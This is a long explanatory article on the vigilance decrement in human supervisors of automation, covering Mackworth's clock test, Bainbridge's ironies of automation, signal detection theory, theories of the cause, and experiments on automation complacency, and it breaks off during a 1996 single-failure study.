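# Vigilance decrement in the supervision of automated systems: rest rules, second-person checks and the review of AI-generated code

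## What is the vigilance decrement, and what is it not?

The vigilance decrement is the decline in detection, or the slowing of response, that occurs as a person keeps watching for rare signals. It affects long-distance driving, factory inspection, air traffic control and patient monitoring, and it matters more as machines take over tasks and leave people to supervise. An airline pilot in cruise spends hours monitoring an autopilot that rarely errs, and a programmer may now spend much of the day reviewing code changes written by an AI system. Employers and regulators have responded to lapses in this kind of work with breaks, limits on duty hours, second pilots and second checks. Whether a safeguard helps depends on why the person missed the fault, and the vigilance decrement is only one possible reason.

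### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircraft searched the Bay of Biscay by radar for German submarines. The submarines appeared as small blips on the radar screen, and operators missed more of them the longer they had been on watch. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Research Council chapter on the monitoring work of tank crews, points out that these operators were thoroughly trained and had obvious reasons to try hard. The Royal Air Force turned to the psychologist Norman Mackworth in 1943, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025), a review of the field's concepts and theories. Shalev writes in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* that Mackworth's practical question was how long a radar operator's shift should be.

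The question was hard to answer from patrol flights. An operator who missed a blip late in a flight had been watching the screen for a long time, but he had also been awake for longer, and nobody on board knew how many submarines he should have seen. Mackworth therefore built a task in which he controlled the signals. The human-factors researcher See (2014), in *Vigilance*, describes a clock face without marks or numbers, around which a black pointer moved 0.3 inches every second. Occasionally the pointer made a double jump of 0.6 inches, and the observer had to press a key on seeing it. The session lasted two hours. Shalev gives the rate as 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, which is about one movement in a hundred.

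Researchers call a press after a double jump a hit, a double jump that passes without a press a miss, and a press after an ordinary step a false alarm. The hit rate is the number of hits divided by the number of signals, so an observer who catches 9 of 12 double jumps has a hit rate of 75 percent. False alarms need a separate count because someone who pressed the key every second would have a hit rate of 100 percent but be useless as a lookout.

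Mackworth's observers caught fewer of the double jumps as the two hours went on, and much of the decline came early. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports a drop of about 10 percent after 30 minutes, then a more gradual decline through the rest of the session. See's account is similar, with a sharp fall between the first half-hour and the second, then a slower one.

Other laboratories found the same shape with other displays. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the subject's first 75 years, reproduces three curves from different laboratories, all with about 30 signals an hour. Detection starts at roughly 67, 72 and 85 percent. The two lower curves end a little above 50 percent and the highest at about 75, losses of about 10 to 20 percentage points. Responses also slow down. In an experiment by McCormack, published in 1958 and described in the same history, people took longer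 to respond to signals as a watch of 40 to 50 minutes went on. The definition therefore covers late detection as well as missed signals. A pilot who notices a fault two minutes late may no longer have time to deal with it.

Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals and called the decline "more presumed than established". He was scathing about most of the studies. Experimenters had rarely tested how well their subjects could detect the signal before the watch began, and had given them little practice. Many had averaged the results over 10, 20 or 30 minutes, which hides the period in which performance changes fastest. From the usable data, he concluded that with stationary signals, such as a spot of light, the loss was quick, small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. Moving signals, including Mackworth's pointer, produced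 larger losses, and Teichner attributed the difference to tired eyes.

A great many experiments have found that detection falls over time, but the size of the decline depends on the task, and Mackworth's clock test is among the tasks that show it most strongly. Researchers also disagree about why detection falls. Observers may get worse at telling signals from non-signals, become more reluctant to report doubtful ones, or stop looking for a while.

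A decrement is also a change over time, so it differs from a low level of detection. *Vigilance and Target Detection* summarises experiments from the 1960s in which Adams and colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources for several hours. Detection declined little or not at all, but people missed signals throughout. Jerison, by contrast, had observers watch three displays at once and saw performance fall from the first signal onward. The chapter does not resolve this conflict. In a real job, a high miss rate is not evidence of a vigilance decrement. Identifying a decrement requires comparing detection early in the watch with detection later on.

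### What automation leaves to people

Mackworth's observers only had to watch and report, whereas people who supervise automation usually also have to take over the task if the machine fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problems with this arrangement in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper that engineers still cite. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar process industries, with some examples from the flight deck.

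Bainbridge's argument starts with the designer, who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, whether or not people do them well. These tasks amount to monitoring the automatic system and taking over when something goes wrong, and Bainbridge held that automation undermines the operator's ability to do both.

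She concluded from Mackworth's work that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which very little happens. It was therefore "humanly impossible" for people to watch for unlikely abnormalities, and plants needed automatic alarms to do it. But an operator would still have to notice when the alarm system failed, and operators do not closely watch a system that has behaved acceptably for a long time. Managers might require the operator to keep a log, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

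She also describes a deeper problem, unrelated to the length of the watch. The company installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so an operator cannot check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly. The operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. It is odd to rely on human judgement for this check if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job.

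Taking over is also hard. Manual skill decays without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again, and operators have to take over when the process is behaving strangely and demands more skill than usual. They also lack a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants by hand might arrive a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have time to do this. These are failures to cope with a fault after noticing it, so better monitoring won't fix them.

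"Impossible" overstates what Mackworth found. After a fall of about 10 percent, an observer still catches most of what he caught at the start, and whether that is tolerable depends on the consequences of a miss. Her remark that people stop checking a machine with a good record is a separate claim, and she offered no data for it in the paper. It has nonetheless become standard in the literature. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2017) lists over-reliance on highly reliable systems, reduced vigilance, poor awareness of what the system is doing, and biased decisions as distinct problems for the supervisor, but groups them all under the label "out-of-the-loop" problem. That label combines failures that need different remedies.

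### One missed fault, several causes

Imagine a pilot at 3 a.m., some hours into an ocean crossing, with the autopilot holding altitude and course. One tank has begun to leak fuel, too slowly to set off an alert, but the quantity on the display is falling further below the figure in the flight plan. The pilot looks at the display several times and does not notice the discrepancy.

Perhaps she has been watching for too long. Time on task is how long a person has been doing a task without a break, and its effects develop over minutes. If she has been monitoring for fifty minutes without a break, the vigilance decrement may explain the miss, and she might well have caught the same drift early in her watch.

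An operator who is slow and inattentive may be short of sleep. Sleep-related fatigue is impairment from too little sleep, long wakefulness or working at the body's low point of the night. It builds up over hours and days, and it can affect her from the first minute of the watch. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* distinguishes alertness, a general readiness to respond that rises and falls slowly with the daily rhythm, from vigilance, which is focused on something in particular, such as a fuel gauge. It proposes that the decrement is a loss of this focus rather than a fall in alertness, although poor alertness makes vigilance worse. Theorists may dispute this account, but the time course supports some distinction of this kind. Shalev reports that the performance of Mackworth's observers declined within half an hour and recovered after a half-hour break, which is too fast for a sleep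 debt to build up or clear.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it has been reliable. It grows over weeks or years as the system keeps working, so a pilot whose fuel system has never been wrong can be complacent from the first minute of a morning flight, even after a good night's sleep. A reliable machine should need less checking, and checking takes effort. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because operators went on making the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. Reduced checking becomes complacency when it goes further than the machine's real failure rate and the consequences of a miss can justify.

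Automation bias is related to complacency, and reliable machines encourage it too. It means relying on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Suppose the pilot does wonder about fuel but takes the unlit warning light as proof that all is well. She has made an omission error, which means she missed a problem that the machine did not flag. If the system instead wrongly recommends pumping fuel into the leaking tank and she complies, she has made a commission error, which means she followed a wrong recommendation. Complacency concerns how much she checks, while automation bias concerns what she accepts as evidence, but the two are often hard to tell apart in the cockpit because a pilot who takes an unlit warning light as proof has no reason to look further.

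If time on task was the problem, the pilot should observe better after a colleague takes the watch for half an hour. But she will not have slept, and her body will still be near its low point at half past three. The break also won't give her any reason to doubt a fuel display that has always been right.

A good night's sleep and a morning departure would deal with the sleepiness. They would also reset her time on task, but that would help only for the first half-hour of watching. She would trust the display as much as before and might never compare it with the plan.

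To address that trust, the airline would have to change how she checks. It could ask her to calculate from the flight plan how much fuel should remain at each point on the route, and to write the figure down before she looks at the display. A leak would then appear as a difference between the two figures, even if no alert had sounded. The order matters, given Bainbridge's remark about logs, because a pilot who copied the displayed quantity would produce a complete record without checking anything. Another idea is to add artificial failures so that people keep looking, but Bainbridge thought it a mistake to make the computer itself appear to fail, because operators would stop trusting it. A better fuel check may make the watch slightly less monotonous, but it doesn't make up for a lack of sleep, and a pilot who is tired enough will get the subtraction wrong.

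On a real flight, time on task, fatigue and complacency grow together. By the sixth hour, the pilot has probably been watching longer without a break, been awake longer, and seen the autopilot work perfectly for five more hours. An investigator who found more missed faults in the sixth hour than in the first could not tell which influence was responsible. Comparing minute 5 with minute 45 of the same watch, as Mackworth's method allows, would isolate time on task. Comparing the opening minutes of a night watch with those of a day watch would isolate fatigue. Isolating complacency would require comparing a machine that has never failed with one that has failed recently, while keeping the hour and the length of the watch constant. Breaks can also make time on task and fatigue harder to separate. A pilot who spends two hours in a bunk returns with her time on task reset to zero and some sleep,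 so if she then catches the leak, nobody can tell whether she needed the break from watching or the sleep.

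## What declines during a watch, and why?

An observer's hit rate can fall because the observer has become worse at picking out signals, more reluctant to report them or less attentive, and the remedy depends on the cause. A clearer display would help a pilot who cannot pick out a fuel discrepancy, and an instruction to report anything doubtful would help one who is holding back, but neither would do much for a pilot who isn't looking. The hit rate alone does not show which cause is responsible. Since the early 1960s, psychologists have tried to distinguish these causes with signal detection theory, which uses false alarms as well as hits.

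### Signal detection theory, with an example

In signal detection theory, every event gives the observer some amount of evidence that a signal is present. The amount varies because events differ and perception is noisy. Signals give more evidence on average than non-signals, but the two ranges overlap, so a faint signal can look less convincing than an odd non-signal. The observer therefore needs a cutoff, and reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds it.

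Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average evidence from signals and the average evidence from non-signals, measured in standard deviations. The response criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff, measured from the point halfway between those two averages. An observer with a positive c wants more evidence than a neutral observer would. Nobody can measure the evidence directly, but if it follows a normal curve with the same spread for signals and non-signals, a researcher can calculate both quantities from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

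d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. It turns 50 percent into 0, 84 percent into about 1 and 16 percent into about −1.

Suppose an observer begins a watch with 85 percent hits and 5 percent false alarms. Since z(0.85) is 1.04 and z(0.05) is −1.64, her d′ is about 2.7 and her c is 0.30. Half an hour later her hit rate is 70 percent, and z(0.70) is 0.52. If her false alarm rate has fallen to 1.6 percent, z(0.016) is −2.14, so d′ is still about 2.7 but c has risen to 0.81. In that case she can tell signals from non-signals as well as before but has become more reluctant to report a signal.

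If her false alarms have stayed at 5 percent, d′ has dropped to about 2.2, so she has become worse at telling signals from non-signals. Her c has also risen, to 0.56, although she still reports at the same level of evidence. The signals now give her less evidence on average, which lowers the halfway point from which c is measured.

Lapses of attention can distort the estimates of d′ and c. Suppose she is as sharp and as willing to report as she was at the start, but she isn't paying attention during 18 percent of events and doesn't respond to them. Her hit rate falls to 70 percent and her false-alarm rate to 4.1 percent. The formulas then give a lower d′ and a higher c, even though neither has changed while she is watching.

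| What has changed | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (start of the watch) | 85% | 5% | 2.7 | 0.30 |
| Stricter criterion | 70% | 1.6% | 2.7 | 0.81 |
| Lower sensitivity | 70% | 5% | 2.2 | 0.56 |
| Lapses on 18% of events | 70% | 4.1% | 2.3 | 0.61 |

Lower sensitivity and lapses are almost impossible to distinguish here if researchers record only whether the observer pressed the key. Over 200 non-signals, an observer with lower sensitivity would give about ten false alarms and one who lapses would give about eight, a difference that chance could easily produce.

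### The dispute over sensitivity

Early experimenters mostly ignored false alarms or treated them as guesses to be subtracted from the score. According to *The vigilance decrement*, that changed after the psychologist Donald Broadbent explained signal detection theory to his colleagues at a 1961 symposium. He suspected that observers became stricter about reporting signals during a watch while their sensitivity stayed the same. In 1963, he and Margaret Gregory reported experiments that supported this, but the hit rate in their study had not fallen, so there was no vigilance decrement to explain.

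In the same year, Jane Mackworth and Taylor reached the opposite conclusion. Their observers watched a steadily moving clock hand for brief pauses. Sensitivity fell as the watch went on, even when observers had to choose between alternatives, a procedure in which reluctance to report makes no difference.

Broadbent and Gregory tried again in 1965. A light flashed every 3.5 seconds, and the signal was a slightly brighter flash. Observers answered yes or no to every flash and said whether they were sure. Sensitivity again held steady. Broadbent and Gregory suggested that it might fall only in tasks that required difficult sensory adjustments. But Mackworth and Taylor had found a decline in both easy and hard versions of their task (d′ from 3.0 down to 1.0), and Broadbent and Gregory's tasks were in the middle of that range.

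In later experiments with brighter flashes as the signals, Jane Mackworth found that sensitivity fell when the flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly. She also compared her steadily moving hand with the jumping pointer of Norman Mackworth's clock test, and found that sensitivity fell only with the hand. The decrement in the clock test, which is the best-known vigilance decrement, may therefore involve no loss of sensitivity.

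By 1977 Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, had summarised several dozen studies. Observers consistently became stricter about reporting a signal, and this often accounted for the whole fall in hits. Where sensitivity fell significantly, it fell by about 20 percent.

Raja Parasuraman sorted the published experiments by design and found that sensitivity fell only where events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. He then tested this with sounds, in an experiment published in 1979. Some listeners had to report when a burst of noise contained a tone, so everything they needed was in the burst. Others heard a series of tones and had to report any that was slightly louder than usual, so they had to remember the usual loudness. The sounds came either 15 or 30 times a minute, for three 15-minute blocks. Hits and false alarms fell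 in all four groups, which points to a stricter criterion in each. Sensitivity fell only in the group that had to remember the standard at the fast rate.

The result was well controlled, but memory may not explain it. *The vigilance decrement* suggests that the cause could be how closely the louder tone resembled the tones around it. The brain responds less and less to a repeated stimulus, and this could also weaken its response to a signal that is nearly the same. A tone in a burst of noise is different enough to avoid this effect.

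In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992, covering 138 conditions. For each condition, they divided the fall in sensitivity between the first and last periods by a measure of the unexplained variation in the scores. The mean effect was 0.73 and the median 0.55, and sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions. They concluded that the loss was much more widespread than Parasuraman had thought. Event rate still mattered a great deal in some tasks. When observers compared a sensory signal with a remembered standard, the predicted loss rose from almost nothing at the slowest rates to about 1.0 at the fastest.

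An effect of 0.73 is substantial by the usual conventions, but it is a ratio and cannot be converted into a number of missed signals. It also depends on how well the original studies measured sensitivity. Thomson, Besner and Smilek questioned those measurements in 2016, arguing that modern vigilance tasks are so short or so easy that observers give almost no false alarms, which makes a stricter criterion look like a loss of sensitivity.

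When false alarms are very rare, an observer who becomes stricter can look as if she has become less sensitive. Suppose her true false-alarm rate is 0.1 percent. In a block with 200 non-signals, she will probably give no false alarms. She then becomes stricter, so her hit rate falls from 85 to 70 percent and her true false-alarm rate falls to about 0.02 percent. She again gives no false alarms. The researcher sees fewer hits and no change in false alarms, which is the pattern for lower sensitivity. The researcher cannot calculate d′ from a false-alarm rate of zero, because z(0) is minus infinity. If the researcher replaces both zeros with the same small number, the whole fall in hits counts as a loss of sensitivity.

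Thomson and colleagues demonstrated this with a task in which participants pressed a key when they saw the name of a four-legged animal. For one group, all the other words named ordinary objects. For the other group, some named animals without four legs, and these lures produced enough false alarms to measure. When the researchers compared only the responses to targets and lures, they found that participants adopted a stricter criterion as the task went on but did not lose sensitivity. When they included the easier non-target words, the same data showed a loss of sensitivity.

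Fraulini and colleagues replied in 2017 that the argument had theoretical, methodological and procedural faults. *The vigilance decrement* agrees with them on one point, that Thomson and colleagues passed over much of the older literature. The criticism is fair, because most of Mackworth and Taylor's conditions produced plenty of false alarms, so a shortage of false alarms cannot explain the decline they found. But Thomson and colleagues were right about some modern studies. In a large dataset that Luna and colleagues published in 2021, sensitivity seemed to fall only among participants who gave almost no false alarms to begin with. In simulations the same year, McCarley and colleagues found that A′, a popular alternative to d′, falls whenever the criterion moves away from neutral, even if true sensitivity is constant.

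### How researchers detect lapses

Jerison and Pickett suggested in 1963 that observers sometimes stop attending to the display. Researchers took much longer to find a way to measure these lapses, because two measurements, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, cannot determine the three unknowns of sensitivity, criterion and lapse rate.

McCarley and Yamani solved the problem in 2021 by varying the strength of the signal. The percentage of "signal" reports, plotted against signal strength, normally forms an S-shaped curve. A stricter observer needs a stronger signal before she reports it, so the whole curve moves sideways. Lower sensitivity makes the curve less steep. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because an observer who isn't attending misses even the most obvious signals. Guesses made during lapses raise the bottom, because some of them report signals that were never there.

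McCarley and Yamani compared the curves from the first and last parts of a visual watch by 99 young adults. They found evidence of all three changes: lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. Gyles, Yusuke and McCarley (2021) reported an online repetition in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*. They found decisive evidence for more lapses and strong evidence for a stricter criterion, but only "anecdotal" evidence for lower sensitivity, which in statistics means hardly any.

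In 2022, Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the same analysis to Luna's dataset of 553 people, who had watched for an arrow displaced slightly up or down. Again, the criterion and the lapse rate changed but sensitivity did not. This may be consistent with McCarley and Yamani, because the arrow was one of a row and its neighbours may have served as a reference on the screen. If they did, Parasuraman's rule would predict no loss of sensitivity.

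Gyles, Yamani and McCarley review this work in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* and attribute most of the fall in hits to a stricter criterion. Lower sensitivity, where it occurs, seems to reduce the hit rate only slightly. These experiments mostly involved short watches by volunteers, so the proportions could differ in a two-hour watch. Still, the evidence for stricter criteria is very strong, and the evidence for lapses is good and growing. Loss of sensitivity is best supported for fast tasks that require comparison with a remembered standard.

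### Theories of the cause

Signal detection theory describes what has changed but not why. Observers might become stricter because they have learned how rare signals are, or because they no longer care. Psychologists have proposed many explanations, and most of the current debate is about five of them.

**Expectancy** is the simplest explanation. Observers begin a watch expecting too many signals, discover that signals are rare, and adjust. Craig developed this idea in the 1970s, proposing that observers gradually match their number of reports to the number of signals.

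The observer in the worked example fits this very well if one event in twenty is a signal. In 1,000 events there are 50 signals and 950 non-signals. At the start she gives about 43 hits and 48 false alarms, or roughly 90 reports. After her criterion becomes stricter, she gives 35 hits and 15 false alarms, so her 50 reports match the number of signals. She misses seven or eight more signals but raises about 32 fewer false alarms. If a miss is less than about four times as bad as a false alarm, she is doing her job better than when she started, but for a radar operator looking for submarines a miss is obviously worse than that.

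If expectancy is the cause, the criterion should become stricter while sensitivity stays the same, and observers who already know the true signal rate should show little decrement. *The vigilance decrement* reports that Craig reanalysed 30 published studies in 1978 and found that observers typically reported too many signals at first and then fewer. But learning the signal rate would not reduce sensitivity, so expectancy cannot explain the loss of sensitivity in Parasuraman's fast memory task. It also does not easily explain the recovery that Norman Mackworth observed after a half-hour break, since a rest gives the observer no new information about how often signals occur.

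**Resource depletion** has been the most popular theory of the vigilance decrement in human-factors research. According to this theory, the effort of monitoring gradually uses up a limited capacity to process information. Sensitivity should then decline over time, and more steeply if the task is demanding or events come quickly. Parasuraman's experiment and the effect of event rate in the 1995 meta-analysis are both consistent with this prediction.

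The theory also implies that watching is hard work, contrary to the old view that it is dull and demands too little. Grier, Warm and colleagues tested this in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (2003). They asked 64 students to act as quality inspectors for 50 minutes. Three green dots appeared on a screen 20 times a minute, and in one display out of twenty an outer dot was too far from the centre, which represented a faulty part. Half of the students pressed a key for each faulty part. The other half pressed for each good part and did nothing for a faulty one, a task that other researchers had designed to make people respond mindlessly.

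Detection fell in both groups, but less among the students who pressed for good parts. Both groups rated the task's workload almost the same on a standard questionnaire, near the upper end of the scale and far above the rating other students gave sorting cards. Students who filled in a stress questionnaire were also more distressed after the watch than the card sorters were after their task. Grier and colleagues concluded that observers were making an effort rather than drifting into mindlessness.

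Later studies have confirmed that watching feels like hard work, but this finding is weaker as evidence for depletion. The students rated their workload only once, after the watch, so the ratings cannot show that anything was depleted during it. Only 16 people in each group completed the workload questionnaire, too few to rule out a moderate difference between the groups. And someone who repeatedly has to bring her attention back to the task might well find the watch exhausting without any depletion.

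Other results count against the depletion theory more directly. Esterman and Rothlein (2019), in *Models of sustained attention*, note that easier tasks sometimes produce larger decrements, even though they should use less of any resource. Critics also object that nobody has specified the resource. The abstract of *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) calls the theory "at best a qualitative and vague model".

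**Mindlessness** theories attribute the decline to boredom. Repetitive events give the mind too little to do, so attention drifts to other things. If so, observers should report more off-task thoughts as the watch goes on, and the people whose minds wander most should show the steepest decline. Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*. They gave 310 undergraduates a ten-minute online task that required pressing a key for every digit except 3. The task paused at 15 points for students to report where their attention had been. Over the ten minutes, accuracy fell and mind wandering rose. Students whose mind wandering increased more also tended to lose more accuracy (the correlation between the two trends was −0.48).

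The correlation is moderately strong, but it doesn't show which change caused the other. A student who is doing badly may give up and start to daydream. The average rating was also only 1.6 on a scale from 1 (completely on task) to 5 (completely off task), so most students said they were paying attention most of the time.

Boredom alone does not explain the high workload that Grier and colleagues found. Fortenbaugh, DeGutis and Esterman write in *Recent theoretical, neural, and clinical advances in sustained attention research* that making a task more attractive, for example by displaying pleasant images, has either failed to improve performance or made it worse. Melrose and colleagues reported in 2019 that detection by jumping spiders fell from 57 to 40 percent over about twelve minutes, a decline shaped much like the human one. Daydreaming is not an obvious explanation for the spiders'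 decline, but the brain's weakening response to repeated stimuli might be.

**Resource-control theory** combines parts of depletion and mindlessness. Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed it in *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention* (2015). They held that mental capacity stays constant during a watch and that mind wandering is the mind's normal state. Keeping attention on a task requires control, which weakens with time, so unrelated thoughts take up a growing share of that capacity. Performance suffers once the task is left with less capacity than it needs. The theory accounts for both the effort that observers report and the rise in mind wandering that Schwartzman and colleagues measured.

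Under this theory, performance should decline sooner on a demanding task, since it needs a larger share. The larger decrements in some easy tasks are therefore hard to explain under this theory too. They may occur because people deliberately let their minds wander when they think a task is easy. Esterman and Rothlein cite studies that found more intentional mind wandering in easier tasks. They also note that the theory does not explain why staying in control should take effort.

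According to the opportunity-cost model, vigilance declines because attending to one task means giving up others, and these alternatives become more attractive the longer a person stays on a dull task. The feeling of effort reflects the value of what the person is giving up. If the model is right, a large enough reward for staying on the task should remove the decrement.

Fortenbaugh and colleagues describe two experiments in which pictures of cities and mountains faded into one another. Participants had to press a key for each city but not for mountains. In one experiment, small payments for each correct response improved overall accuracy but did not stop it from declining. In the other, participants could win $18 by not pressing the key for one particular mountain. The experimenters withheld this reward until the end of the ten-minute run, and the decrement disappeared. The proposed explanation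 is that small payments become less motivating as fewer of them remain to be won, whereas a single large prize keeps its value throughout the run.

In a study by Hopstaken and colleagues, people worked for two hours on a memory task and got steadily worse. The experimenters then told them that good performance would shorten the rest of the session, and accuracy returned to its early level. If the first two hours had exhausted a mental resource, a change in incentives should not have restored it. A defender of depletion could reply that people keep some of the resource in reserve, but assuming a hidden reserve makes the theory very difficult to refute.

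But motivation can't be the whole explanation. The wartime radar operators had far stronger reasons to concentrate than $18, and they still missed submarines. Norman Mackworth found that urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect on the decrement, while a telephone call in the middle of the watch helped. The opportunity-cost model is compatible with the failure of encouragement, which changes neither the reward nor the alternatives, but the radar operators are harder to explain. A prize that works for ten minutes also might not work for two hours.

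These theories are compatible, and different mechanisms probably matter in different jobs. An inspector who has just moved to a production line with few faults may start to need stronger evidence before reporting one, for the reasons Craig gave. A colleague who has worked on the line for ten years already knows the fault rate, but he may miss faults because his mind has wandered.

### Judgements about symbols

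Nearly all of this research concerns faint flashes, quiet tones and small differences in position. People who supervise automated systems more often read numbers and text, where the signal is easy to see but its meaning is hard to judge. Psychologists call this kind of work a cognitive vigilance task, and the results from such tasks are much less consistent.

Gyles and colleagues list the conflicting findings. In 1984, Warm and colleagues showed people pairs of digits. Detection fell over time when a signal was any pair differing by no more than 1, but it rose when the pair's sum also had to be within a certain range. In 1987, Loeb and colleagues could not reproduce the improvement. Several other experiments found little or no change, but in a 2019 study by Claypoole and colleagues, the hit rate dropped by about 35 percentage points between the first six minutes and the next six.

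The way researchers measured performance probably explains some of this. Signal detection theory assumes that evidence varies by degree, which is reasonable for the brightness of a flash. But two digits either differ by no more than 1 or they don't, and anyone who reads them properly will get the answer right. Errors in such a task are more likely to be guesses or slips than the result of weak evidence, so a calculated fall in d′ may not reflect a reduced ability to discriminate.

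Some supposedly symbolic tasks partly tested eyesight. Mouloua and Parasuraman asked people to watch for lowercase letters among capitals, and found the largest losses when the letters appeared away from the centre of vision or with distracting letters around them. In another study, the experimenters covered digits with visual noise. A decline under these conditions could well be the usual sensory decrement.

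Gyles and colleagues designed an experiment to avoid both problems. Participants imagined they were cybersecurity officers, and every 1.5 seconds they saw four three-digit numbers showing activity on four servers. The numbers averaged 490 for normal activity and 510 for malicious activity, both with a standard deviation of 20. Even perfect use of a single number would give a d′ of only 1.0, but averaging all four halves the standard deviation to 10 and raises the best possible d′ to 2.0. Participants could read the numbers easily but had to judge whether, taken together, they were too high. One display in five showed malicious activity, and the watch lasted 12 minutes.

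The researchers compared the first and last four minutes of results from 180 people. The hit rate fell by 1 percentage point and the false-alarm rate by slightly less, but neither change was distinguishable from zero. Response times did not change. Using a statistical model, the researchers found three changes whose small effects on the hit rate partly cancelled out. Lapses rose from about 5 to 7 percent of displays, and participants became less likely to guess "malicious" during a lapse. But when they were attending, they estimated the average more accurately than at the start, perhaps because they had learned to take in more of the four numbers. Their cutoff did not change.

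The stable cutoff is unusual, and the instructions may explain it. Participants knew that normal activity averaged below 500 and malicious activity above it, so they could remember a number rather than an impression of brightness or loudness. The improvement while attending is harder to reconcile with resource depletion, particularly since participants rated the mental effort at about 80 out of 100. It is also a problem for resource-control theory, under which estimates should get worse as other thoughts take up more capacity. The lapses fit better with attention that sometimes switches off completely than with attention that gradually declines.

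The experiment by Gyles and colleagues is the most careful test of symbolic monitoring in the group, but its nearly flat result has limits. The researchers excluded 20 people for failing to reach a minimum sensitivity in the three blocks, which could have removed some whose performance collapsed late in the watch. The watch was also short, at twelve minutes, although Claypoole's participants showed their large drop in the same time. The frequency of signals may be a more important difference. Signals made up 20 percent of the displays for Gyles and colleagues, 10 percent or less for Warm, and 2 percent or less for Claypoole. If symbolic monitoring deteriorates because signals are rare, this experiment will greatly underestimate the decline in a job where faults are rarer than one in a hundred.

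## Do trained people supervising automation miss more as time passes?

Mackworth's observers only watched. A pilot supervising an autopilot also talks to air traffic control, reads checklists and plans the descent, and she has done all of this thousands of times. These other duties might protect her from the vigilance decrement by breaking up the watch, or they might make her miss faults for reasons Mackworth never studied. A vigilance decrement is a fall in detection during the watch. If detection is poor from the start, the problem is a failure to check, which a shorter watch would not fix.

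### An automatic monitor that sometimes fails

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes two experiments with 40 people in total. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a technical report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), gives the details of what appears to be the first experiment.

Twenty-four adults worked on a simple flight simulation with three tasks on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a target centred and switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at a set level. The third task was to watch four gauges for faults, most of which an automatic system corrected. A pointer moved away from its normal position sixteen times every ten minutes. If the automation caught the fault, a red light came on and the pointer went back within four seconds. If the automation missed it, a green "OK" light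 stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

For one group, the automation was equally reliable in every ten-minute block. It caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5 percent) for some of these participants and 9 of the 16 (56 percent) for the others. For the other group, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The experiment ran for twelve blocks, in four half-hour sessions. The experimenters told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but warned them that the automation was imperfect and they had to catch whatever it missed.

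The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but in every later block, people with the changing automation caught significantly more of the faults that the automation missed. Their detection rate passed 80 percent after the fourth block, while the rate for people with the constant automation stayed low. The 1993 paper reports that the constant group did substantially worse after about 20 minutes.

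The gap between the groups widened because the group with changing automation improved while the other stayed poor throughout, so the widening doesn't show a vigilance decrement. Both groups had detected faults well while practising without automation, so detection worsened when the automation took over the gauges. This failure to check appeared within half an hour, which means complacency can develop without years of uneventful flights. The data could still contain a smaller decrement, because participants had only ten minutes of practice and learning early in a task can hide or delay a decline (Rann and Almor, 2025, *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*).

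Parasuraman and colleagues checked several other explanations. The groups performed equally well on the joystick and fuel tasks, so the better monitors had not neglected their other work. They also responded no more slowly. People whose automation caught 56 percent of the faults were no better at finding the rest than people whose automation caught 87.5 percent. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that complacency comes from a machine's good record, because automation that misses about 44 percent of faults has a poor record. The researchers' explanation, taken from the psychologist Ellen Langer, was that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and don't revise it while the device keeps behaving the same way. However, the experiment divided 24 people among four patterns of reliability, too few to rule out a moderate effect of the reliability level.

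In the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off, so participants had to catch all 16 faults per block themselves. People who had worked with constant automation caught more faults than before, but still fewer than the other group.

In another experiment in the 1993 paper, people only had to watch the gauges. Their detection was very efficient, and it made no difference whether the automation's reliability was constant or changing. If boredom had caused the misses, these people should have done worst, since they had the dullest job. The misses came when people had to divide their attention among several tasks, one of which was automated, and half an hour's rest would not have changed that.

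Another experiment in the 1992 report also suggests that people supervise poorly when they have manual work to do. Automation took over one of the three tasks for ten minutes at a time, and the software occasionally did something odd, such as switching off a pump late. Participants later reported noticing 50 percent of the oddities in the joystick task, 40 percent in the gauge task and 25 percent in the fuel task. Each figure comes from only six people and depends on their memory, and none shows whether they noticed fewer as time went on.

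### One failure in half an hour

In these experiments the automation missed between 2 and 7 faults every ten minutes, a rate that would be unacceptable in an aircraft. For *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman therefore had the automation fail only once. More participants caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than when it came in the last ten.

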